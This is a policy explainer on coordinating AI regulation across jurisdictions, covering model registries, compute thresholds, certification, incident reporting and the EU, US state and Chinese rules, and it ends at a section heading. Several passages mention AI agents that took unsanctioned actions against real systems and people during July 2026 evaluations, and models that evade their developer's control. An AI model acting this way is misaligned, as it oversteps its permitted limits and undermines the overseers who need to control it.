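# Instruments for coordinating AI rules across jurisdictions: registries, certification and emergency response

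## The instruments and the problem they address

Coordinating AI rules across jurisdictions means making the requirements of separate legal systems compatible, so that one government can rely on what another knows or has decided about an AI model. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make and enforce rules, such as China, California or the European Union. The tools for coordination include official registries of models, certificates that more than one government accepts, shared incident reports and joint emergency plans. Governments have long used such tools in older fields, from aviation to banking. For the most capable AI models, they have built some of these tools domestically but very few across borders.

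### Why separate national rules fall short

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models. In 2025, American companies produced 50 notable models and Chinese companies produced 30, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

People use those models nearly everywhere, because a trained model is a computer file containing a very large set of numbers called weights. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. The difference matters greatly to a regulator, because a company can alter or switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Stauffacher points out in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) that several of the best Chinese models are open in this way, and that people in other countries can run and modify them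 freely.

An AI model can cause harm far from the country where it was developed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but a user may produce it in any country the model reaches. That country's government can prosecute the user but has much less power over the developer, a foreign company that it can neither license nor tax. The paper examines twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, and finds that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

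Countries that depend on foreign models are also exposed to the decisions of the developer's government. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed the government's letter, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Customers abroad went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and the model came back the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

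The rules differ in kind as well as in strictness. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. The US federal government asks developers to submit new models for review before release but does not license them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

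### Three goals that need different remedies

Officials speak of "harmonising" AI rules for at least three reasons, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for the others.

One reason to coordinate AI rules across jurisdictions is to reduce danger. A developer that takes a risk with a powerful model does not bear all the damage if things go wrong, and some of it may fall on people whose government had no say. Economists call such harm an externality. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives these cross-border harms as one reason for international action and the removal of regulatory obstacles to innovation as another.

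Removing obstacles mostly means sparing firms duplicate procedures, such as running the same test for five authorities. How much firms would save is disputed. Stauffacher calls divergence expensive and expects the expense to push states and developers towards common methods. Schwab and colleagues report the contrary argument that a company can keep the trained model identical in every market and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and others the bare minimum at little cost. If that is right, negotiators should not count on industry to press for common rules. The argument weakens when a law requires changes to the model itself, because keeping several versions of a frontier model costs far more than keeping several sets of documents. For this reason, some scholars expect the EU's safety measures to become a worldwide baseline among the companies that sign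 up to them.

Governments also fear that strict rules will send developers to the laxest jurisdiction, a move known as regulatory arbitrage. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a proposed stability board that would, among other tasks, stop technology companies from "hiding behind corporate domiciles". The risk depends on how a law is written. A rule about where a company trains its models gives it a reason to leave, but relocating does not exempt it from rules about what it may sell in a market that is too valuable to abandon.

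If two governments agree to accept each other's undemanding safety test, firms save money but the models remain as dangerous as before. If both governments instead adopt the same demanding test and each insists on running it, the models become less dangerous and firms cannot avoid the test by moving between the two countries. However, every firm pays for testing twice. Both agreements could be called coordination, so negotiators need to decide which goal comes first.

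### The terms and the tools

A *developer* trains a model, and a *deployer* puts it to use in a product or service. *General-purpose AI model* is the EU's legal term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use *training compute* instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is 10^26.

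A *model registry* is an official database in which developers must record their models and specified facts about them. It gives a government a list of who has built which models, though the list includes only what developers have chosen to enter. The other tools depend on this list, since an authority cannot test or withdraw a model it does not know about.

*Validation* means checking that those entries are true and complete. Without the registry, checkers would not know where to look, and they also need access to the developer's records or the model. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see California's law as an attempt to combine the two, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies gain the power to check it.

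*Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body, based on a check, that a product, company or jurisdiction meets a stated standard. A law can make certification a condition of sale. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law, the company may carry it out itself or leave it to an outside body. Certificates are unreliable if the certifier is incompetent, so certifying and testing bodies can themselves receive *accreditation*, a formal statement that they are fit for the work.

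Under *mutual recognition*, each party to an agreement accepts the other's tests or certificates. This requires both parties to have certification, and enough accreditation for each to trust the other's testers. Under *jurisdictional certification*, the proposed International AI Organization would certify a state's whole system of AI oversight and leave individual firms and models to that state.

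Incident reporting and emergency response are for when prevention has failed. A *serious incident* is an event involving an AI system that caused, or nearly caused, harm above a level set in law. Developers or deployers report it to an authority, which can warn others and, with a good registry, identify the model involved. An *AI emergency* is an incident so fast or severe that ordinary reporting and enforcement cannot contain it. Responding to one requires officials who have the legal power to act and already know how to reach their foreign counterparts. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that response capacity "exists on paper only".

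### From national registries to one international body

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made an early proposal for a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Their starting point was that, in July 2023, government officials knew only what companies had decided to tell them about the new models.

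The three authors wanted each country to register models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would have to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in an existing department, such as Commerce or Energy, could run the registry at first. To enforce registration, the law would prohibit anyone from deploying an unregistered model or using its services. Because the ban would also apply to customers, they would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

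Registration would not impose any other duty at first. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the EU's draft law at the time, which would have put details of models in a public database and attached further requirements. They expected most of those who registered to mean no harm, and saw this as an advantage because anyone who stayed out would attract attention. They proposed penalties for deceptive entries, with removal from the registry as the minimum, but no method for detecting deception. They also did not explain how one country's registry would connect with another's.

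By September 2023 there were enough ideas for international bodies to need sorting. *International AI Institutions*, which the Institute for Law & AI published that month under its earlier name, the Legal Priorities Project, covers forty-nine proposals and groups them by function into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
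- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint international research
- distributing benefits and access

The tools for coordinating rules are spread across at least four of the seven kinds of institution. A proposed scientific observatory would, among other tasks, maintain a global incident database and a registry of crucial AI systems. Certifying industries or jurisdictions falls under policy coordination, licensing under enforcement, and early warning under emergency response. A government that wanted all of these tools would have to link several bodies or give one body several jobs, and the reviewers left open which would work better. They found few proposals for emergency response, and they doubted that an international institution could organise countermeasures quickly enough once a dangerous system was in use.

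A year later a group of scientists proposed putting most of these functions in one place. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI researchers from China and the West. Earlier meetings produced the IDAIS (2023) statement from Oxford, which called AI safety a global public good, and the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from Beijing, on limits that no AI system should cross. According to the organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended the third meeting, in Venice.

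IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (8 September 2024) calls on the international community to consider three processes. One of them, emergency preparedness, involves an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopt "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". Experts and safety authorities would add incident reporting and contingency plans. Over time, the body could also set standards for verifying that states enforce their own safety rules. States could hold one another to those standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

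A tripwire, in ordinary usage, is a condition fixed in advance that triggers a set response when a model meets it. The main text does not define the word. Its closest equivalent is the "early-warning threshold", a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. This threshold is part of the second process, a safety assurance framework. Models below it would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment. National frameworks might vary, but the participants wanted states to work towards recognising one another's frameworks.

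The third process was research into verification, so that states could check claims made by developers and, eventually, by other states. The participants wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for this research through funds that would grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

The Venice statement is not binding. The scientists who wrote it left out most of what a treaty would need, including which models to register, what to disclose, who would run the body and how it would vote. The statement is valuable because Chinese and Western researchers agreed that registration, disclosure and emergency plans should be combined, and that domestic authorities should come before any global regime.

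Others doubt that one body will ever perform all of these functions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would each do part of the work. Stauffacher would divide the work deliberately. Binding international rules would cover only extreme risks, such as loss of control over frontier systems. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident formats, and decide the rest for themselves.

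### Who has what in December 2026

Governments have moved faster on domestic AI rules than on coordinating them with each other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in three US states that require developers to report incidents and to write safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks. New York has gone furthest towards a registry, with a portal for registering developers that opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). China registers models instead, as Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI, explained in remarks in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The EU has a partial equivalent, since developers must notify the European Commission of models above the EU's compute threshold. None of the arrangements in the table requires one jurisdiction to accept another's tests or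 certificates.

| Jurisdiction | Instruments | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluation and incident reporting for the largest general-purpose models | Binding | Schwab and colleagues |
| United States (federal) | Government review of frontier models before release | Voluntary, no licensing | Congressional Research Service |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reporting | Binding since January 2026 | Mills |
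| New York | Developer registration, safety frameworks, incident reporting | Enacted; developers must register by 1 January 2027 | Chip Dispatch |
| Illinois | Safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside audits | Enacted July 2026; first duties start 1 January 2027 | Mills; AEI |
| China | Registration and safety assessment of generative models before public release | Binding | ITU |
| Nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer | Evaluation bodies; incident reporting through older regimes | Mostly non-binding; few evaluation bodies can act on their findings | Schwab and colleagues |

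## Choosing what the rules attach to: model, application or developer

A government regulating AI has to decide what its rules apply to. It can regulate an application, such as a hiring tool or a medical device. It can regulate a general-purpose model, whatever people use it for. Or it can regulate the company that builds the model, including what the company does before release. The EU does the first two in one law, while California, New York and Illinois do the third. The choice matters for coordination because two governments cannot easily rely on each other's checks if one has examined a hiring tool and the other a developer's safety plan.

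### Rules for applications

Apart from a short list of banned practices, the strictest rules on applications in the EU's AI Act are those for "high-risk" systems. The Act identifies these systems through two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that those laws require an outside body to check.

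Under Annex III, the classification depends on what the tool is for. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* gives three examples. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV is not, because the applicant uses it outside the employer's control. A tool that schedules interviews falls under recruitment, but the Act exempts it as a narrow procedural task. The same general-purpose model could power all three. Employers cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Employment Spotlight*.

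Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The requirements for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but in July the EU postponed them in an amending law. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment
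- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices

The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The change was meant to have the necessary technical standards ready before the duties begin, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

The delay will have effects beyond 2027 because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years, while a competitor that starts a month later would have to follow them.

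### Rules for models

The AI Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models, which the postponement did not affect. Its duties fall on the developer, regardless of how the model is used. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Developers of such models must test them adversarially, by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. A code of practice sets out the detailed methods, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only the companies that sign it.

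South Korea also attaches duties to a property of the model, but it sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires the model to be state of the art and pass a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category. Even governments that regulate the same thing can set different thresholds, whether or not they agree on how to count FLOP.

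### Rules for developers

California's SB 53 uses training compute to identify companies. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal database AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

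All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

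The law covers only catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
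- evaded the control of its developer or user

A hiring tool that rejects qualified women does not meet this definition, however many it rejects.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as very similar to SB 53 in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires outside audits. The Illinois law puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), including Anthropic and OpenAI (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

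### The arguments for each approach

Supporters of application rules point out that harm depends on use. The same model can shut someone out of work when it ranks job applicants, but not when it writes restaurant menus. Rules for particular uses place requirements on the hiring tool without burdening the menu tool.

Governments also already have regulators for many of these uses. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies that help govern general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions, and nearly four in five existed before AI became part of their work. Such bodies can have influence without a new statute. For example, the AI guidance issued by the central bank of the United Arab Emirates is not legally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

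Countries without a frontier developer have a more practical reason to regulate deployment, since their inspectors and courts can reach local sellers and users more easily than a foreign developer. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these countries are unlikely to constrain frontier developers from abroad and should concentrate on how people deploy models.

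The main objection to attaching rules to applications is that one model can serve thousands of uses. If the model has a flaw, every product built on it may inherit the flaw, and each regulator sees only the products in its own field. Each company that builds on the model would have to look for the same flaw, usually without access to the training data. Inspecting products would also miss some dangerous capabilities. For example, a model's ability to help with a biological weapon comes from its training, and inspecting a hiring tool built on that model would not reveal it.

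Critics also object that application rules take effect too late. An authority can test a capability before release, but it can punish a forbidden use only after it happens. Older reporting rules have a related weakness, because a financial supervisor may hear about data breaches, service outages and suspicious transactions but not about a model failure that causes none of them.

This objection is strong against bans on conduct and weaker against the EU's high-risk regime, which requires checks before sale. Some application rules also cover capabilities. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from selling systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. An authority can enforce this prohibition before there is a victim. However, lawmakers must first anticipate and name the capability,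 which is difficult when a new model's abilities surprise even its developer.

The best argument for regulating the developer is that application rules, and rules that apply only when a model goes on sale, don't deal well with what happens inside the company. Before it has a product or a customer, a developer may use an unreleased model for its own research, protect the weights badly or ignore an alarming test result. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

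*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would extend federal rules to models that developers use only internally. The rules would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies would qualify, and small firms would have no new paperwork. California's legislature gave a similar reason for its own thresholds.

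A small company can still build something dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, because better methods may let developers match today's frontier models with less of it. It proposes reviewing the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually defining frontier models by capability.

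That answer depends on lawmakers updating the thresholds in time. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to act on them. The objection is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but it does not provide another way to regulate a model that has never left the company.

### What twenty governments without frontier developers have done

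The study by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the most detailed evidence on which approach governments choose when the leading developers are elsewhere. It covers twenty jurisdictions: the EU; France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East. None was home to a company that had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. France and Canada came closest, with Mistral AI and Cohere. The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so it is not random.

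Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such systems. The 101 documents they kept include statutes, national strategies and unpassed bills.

The researchers then divided the documents into provisions, normally one for each section of a text. They coded every provision for its legal force and for which of four subjects it addressed:

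- assessment of systemic risk
- evaluation and verification
- prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

When a completed search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. Anthropic's Claude Opus models proposed the coding for most of the records, and a researcher checked each field against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

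Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) were legally binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU.

The figures on prohibitions are the most relevant to the choice between application and model rules. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result regardless of its cause. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

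Governments seem to have legislated where they already had a law they could extend. Prohibitions are most common in areas such as manipulation and child safety, where criminal or online-safety law already covered the underlying conduct. Prohibitions are rarest for the gravest dangers, and only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

South Korea is better treated as an exception to the study's headline finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In the body of the paper, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model.

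The numbers have several limits. The researchers coded what texts require and did not observe what companies do, and the two can differ widely. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI in the four areas, but a Japanese expert told the team that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also counted one provision per section, so a long, finely divided statute scores higher than a short one with the same content. Much of the nearly fourfold ratio comes from the EU, Brazil and Taiwan, which account for more than half of the bans on uses.

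The study excluded defence and national security, where some capability bans may exist. It also excluded ordinary laws with no specific link to general-purpose AI, such as most employment law, so it probably undercounted the rules that apply to AI applications. Its categories are based partly on the EU's own definitions, which helps explain why the EU appears to have the most complete system. The study is good evidence that these governments mostly regulate the people who sell and use AI, but it cannot show that this prevents more harm than regulating models would.

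### One hiring tool in three markets

To see how the approaches divide responsibility, suppose a Chinese company has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns more than $500 million a year and sells access to the model worldwide. A Canadian software company (the vendor) uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and in January 2028 starts selling the tool to employers in Germany, California and Japan.

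In Germany, EU law applies to both foreign companies. The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The tool is high-risk because it ranks applicants. The vendor, which the Act calls the "provider", must use suitable data for any training or testing it does, run a quality-management system and monitor the tool after sale. It must also complete a conformity assessment and keep technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance.

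As the deployer, an employer must tell the affected employees and their representatives before using such a tool, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR. An applicant whose rights a decision significantly affects can demand a clear explanation of the tool's role in it. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* says that a US company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates in the EU may also fall directly under the Act.

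The Chinese developer and the vendor must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the developer will give the vendor so that it can comply, and a breach can lead to a fine. The Act exempts suppliers of many free, open-source components from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The arrangement may work badly when a vendor downloads an open model and has no contact with its developer.

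Under the separate model tier, the developer must also test the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A German authority would normally supervise the tool, because different companies built the tool and the model. If one company had built both, the AI Office would supervise that company.

In California, SB 53 places duties on the Chinese developer alone. Its definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company is based, although the state could have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no assets there. The developer must publish its safety framework and report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The vendor has no duties under SB 53, even if it fine-tunes the model, unless it uses enough compute to become a frontier developer itself. A rejected applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as the ban on employment discrimination.

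Japan has no binding rule of either kind for general-purpose AI. A vendor selling to a government ministry must satisfy a 2026 procurement guideline, which includes checks before release and after a major model update. A private employer in Osaka would face only official guidance and ordinary labour and privacy law.

| Approach | Germany | California | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The vendor answers to the authorities for the tool; the employer must inform staff and explain decisions to applicants | Nothing under SB 53; discrimination law binds the employer | Guidance, plus purchasing conditions if the buyer is a public body |
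| Model | The developer must test the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office | No separate tier | No binding rule |
| Developer | No separate tier | The developer must publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state | No binding rule |

Application rules would be harder to align than model or developer rules. Germany, California and Japan would have to agree on which hiring tools are risky, what applicants deserve to know and what role employees' representatives should play. These are labour law questions, which the three jurisdictions have settled differently for reasons unrelated to AI.

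Rules for models are easier to coordinate because governments can negotiate over a numerical threshold. Schwab and colleagues make this point about definitions. Of the jurisdictions they cover, seventeen define general-purpose AI or a type of it, but fifteen of those rely on a description of the model or its output, which two governments may read differently. Even with a common threshold, governments would still have to agree on tests and on whose results to trust.

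Developer rules look easiest to align because they apply to few companies and mainly produce published safety frameworks, which every government can read. The three US states passed their laws within about ten months, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the results as substantially harmonised and a national standard in practice. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). SB 53 also prepares for wider alignment by requiring the Department of Technology to consider the thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes. However, the American experience is only a partial guide, because the three states share a national market and a legal tradition, and the later two could borrow from California's text.

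A developer rule shared by all three governments would not help an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects in Osaka. Governments that want to prevent both catastrophes and unfair hiring will need rules at more than one level. The most practical division is to align the duties of frontier developers internationally and leave hiring rules to each jurisdiction. The EU's written-agreement rule could connect the two levels, because once the developer has given the vendor the information it needs for Germany, the vendor could reuse much of it to answer questions from regulators and customers in California and Japan.

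## Setting up a registry of AI models

To align the duties of frontier developers, governments first need a registry that identifies these developers and their models. Whoever sets one up must decide which models to include, when developers must register them, what to record, who may read the entries, how often to update them and what to do about developers who don't register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes a proposal on each of these points. Gillian Hadfield, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the 2023 Carnegie commentary that sketched the idea.

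The registry was designed to collect as little information as possible. Every field had to serve a stated purpose, such as letting an authority reach the developer in an emergency, and developers would mostly report what they already knew.

### Which models to include

Ideally, a registry would select models by what they can do. McKernon and colleagues judged in 2024 that capability tests were not good enough for this, so they relied mainly on measures of size. Developers would have to register a model that met any one of four conditions:

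- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a small unit such as a word or part of a word
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers that the model actually uses when it runs
- training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk area or if the model has demonstrably made dangerous work in such an area easier

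The high-risk areas are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself. McKernon and colleagues set the first three thresholds to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation.

The fourth condition would be hard to apply today. Its compute threshold is a thousandth of the main one, and many models above it can write code that would help an attacker. Unless the law defined what counts as a demonstration, the registry could fill up with ordinary coding assistants, though McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep out thousands of low-risk models.

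### Applying a compute threshold

A developer can work out its training compute from its hardware and the length of the training run. An outsider, or a developer planning a new model, can estimate it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model's prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

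Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer must notify the European Commission. It is below California's 10^26, so this model alone does not make the company a frontier developer there. The model meets none of the first three conditions in the 2024 proposal.

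By the same formula, a model of this size passes the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and would pass California's after about 42 trillion. A developer can therefore usually tell before training starts which laws will apply.

The estimate works best for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. If the model above used only 40 billion of its parameters per token, training it would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Putting the total number of parameters into the formula would overestimate the compute tenfold. McKernon and colleagues therefore want developers to report both the total number of parameters and the average number that are active.

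An estimate based on the main run's tokens also leaves out later training, which may use little compute but have a large effect. McKernon and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning with human feedback, which turns a model that completes text, like the original GPT-3, into a conversational one like ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, can add much more compute, because generating each attempt uses compute. Under the 2024 proposal, developers would include all later training in the figure they register.

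Distillation is harder to account for. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens uses only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, however much compute went into the large model.

Training compute also does not reflect how much compute people use when they run the model. A user can often get better answers from the same model by letting it work on a problem for longer, so two customers with different budgets may get quite different capabilities out of one registered model.

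Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, and a registry that uses an old one can list too many models and still miss dangerous ones. McKernon and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight to nine months. At the faster rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2024 would take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25, two years later. Meanwhile, developers keep using more compute, so more models pass the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

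The EU can partly correct both errors, because the Commission can exempt models above the threshold and designate models below it. According to a Commission FAQ, autonomy or use of tools can decide whether a model that powers AI agents is designated. But the Commission can designate only models it knows about. Compute is still the better first filter, because developers can apply it on their own, before any tests.

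### When developers must register

Registration before training gives officials the most time, but the information is least reliable then because the developer cannot yet report the model's final compute or any test results. McKernon and colleagues chose registration just before public release, when the figures are accurate and developers do not have to register experiments that never leave the company. They accepted that a model can do harm earlier, for example if it escapes control during testing or someone steals the weights. They thought governments should eventually get information during development, as they do in other industries. In the United States, companies register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture.

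Waiting until release to register a model looks riskier now than it did in 2024. Developers use unreleased models in their own research, and the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that came to light in July 2026 happened during tests.

The EU sets an earlier deadline. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". For the 400-billion-parameter model, this could be before training begins.

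A registry could combine the two approaches by taking each entry in two stages. Once a developer commits to a training run above the threshold, it would file a short notice with a contact and the planned compute. It would complete the entry before staff start using the model in their ordinary work or customers get access, whichever comes first. The notice would take little extra work, because a company has to calculate the compute anyway to budget for chips.

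### What to record

The entry in the 2024 proposal has eleven parts.

| Part | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Company and model | Legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact; the name, status and release date of each version |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and average active parameters |
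| Compute | FLOP used in all training, including later training, accurate to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5%, and types of data, such as text, images or genetic data |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers, and important innovations |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the cloud provider if there is one |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and source code |
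| Evaluations | Types, methods and results of the tests the developer has run |
| Uses | Main purposes in plain language, and other major uses found during development |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response |

McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to disclose some information that officials might want. Developers would not have to say where their training data came from, because the answer could expose them to lawsuits and they would fight the requirement. They also would not have to say where their data centres are, because that information could help a saboteur.

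Developers near a threshold could use the margins of error to avoid registering on the basis of compute. A developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^25, which is within the 10 percent margin. A law could prevent this by requiring registration from anyone whose own estimate is within 10 percent of the threshold.

The evaluation field has a more serious weakness. The proposal requires no particular test, because no reliable standard tests existed in 2024, so a developer that runs few tests would have fewer bad results to report than a careful competitor. This is less of a problem where another law already requires testing, as the EU's does for models with systemic risk.

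### Who may read the entries

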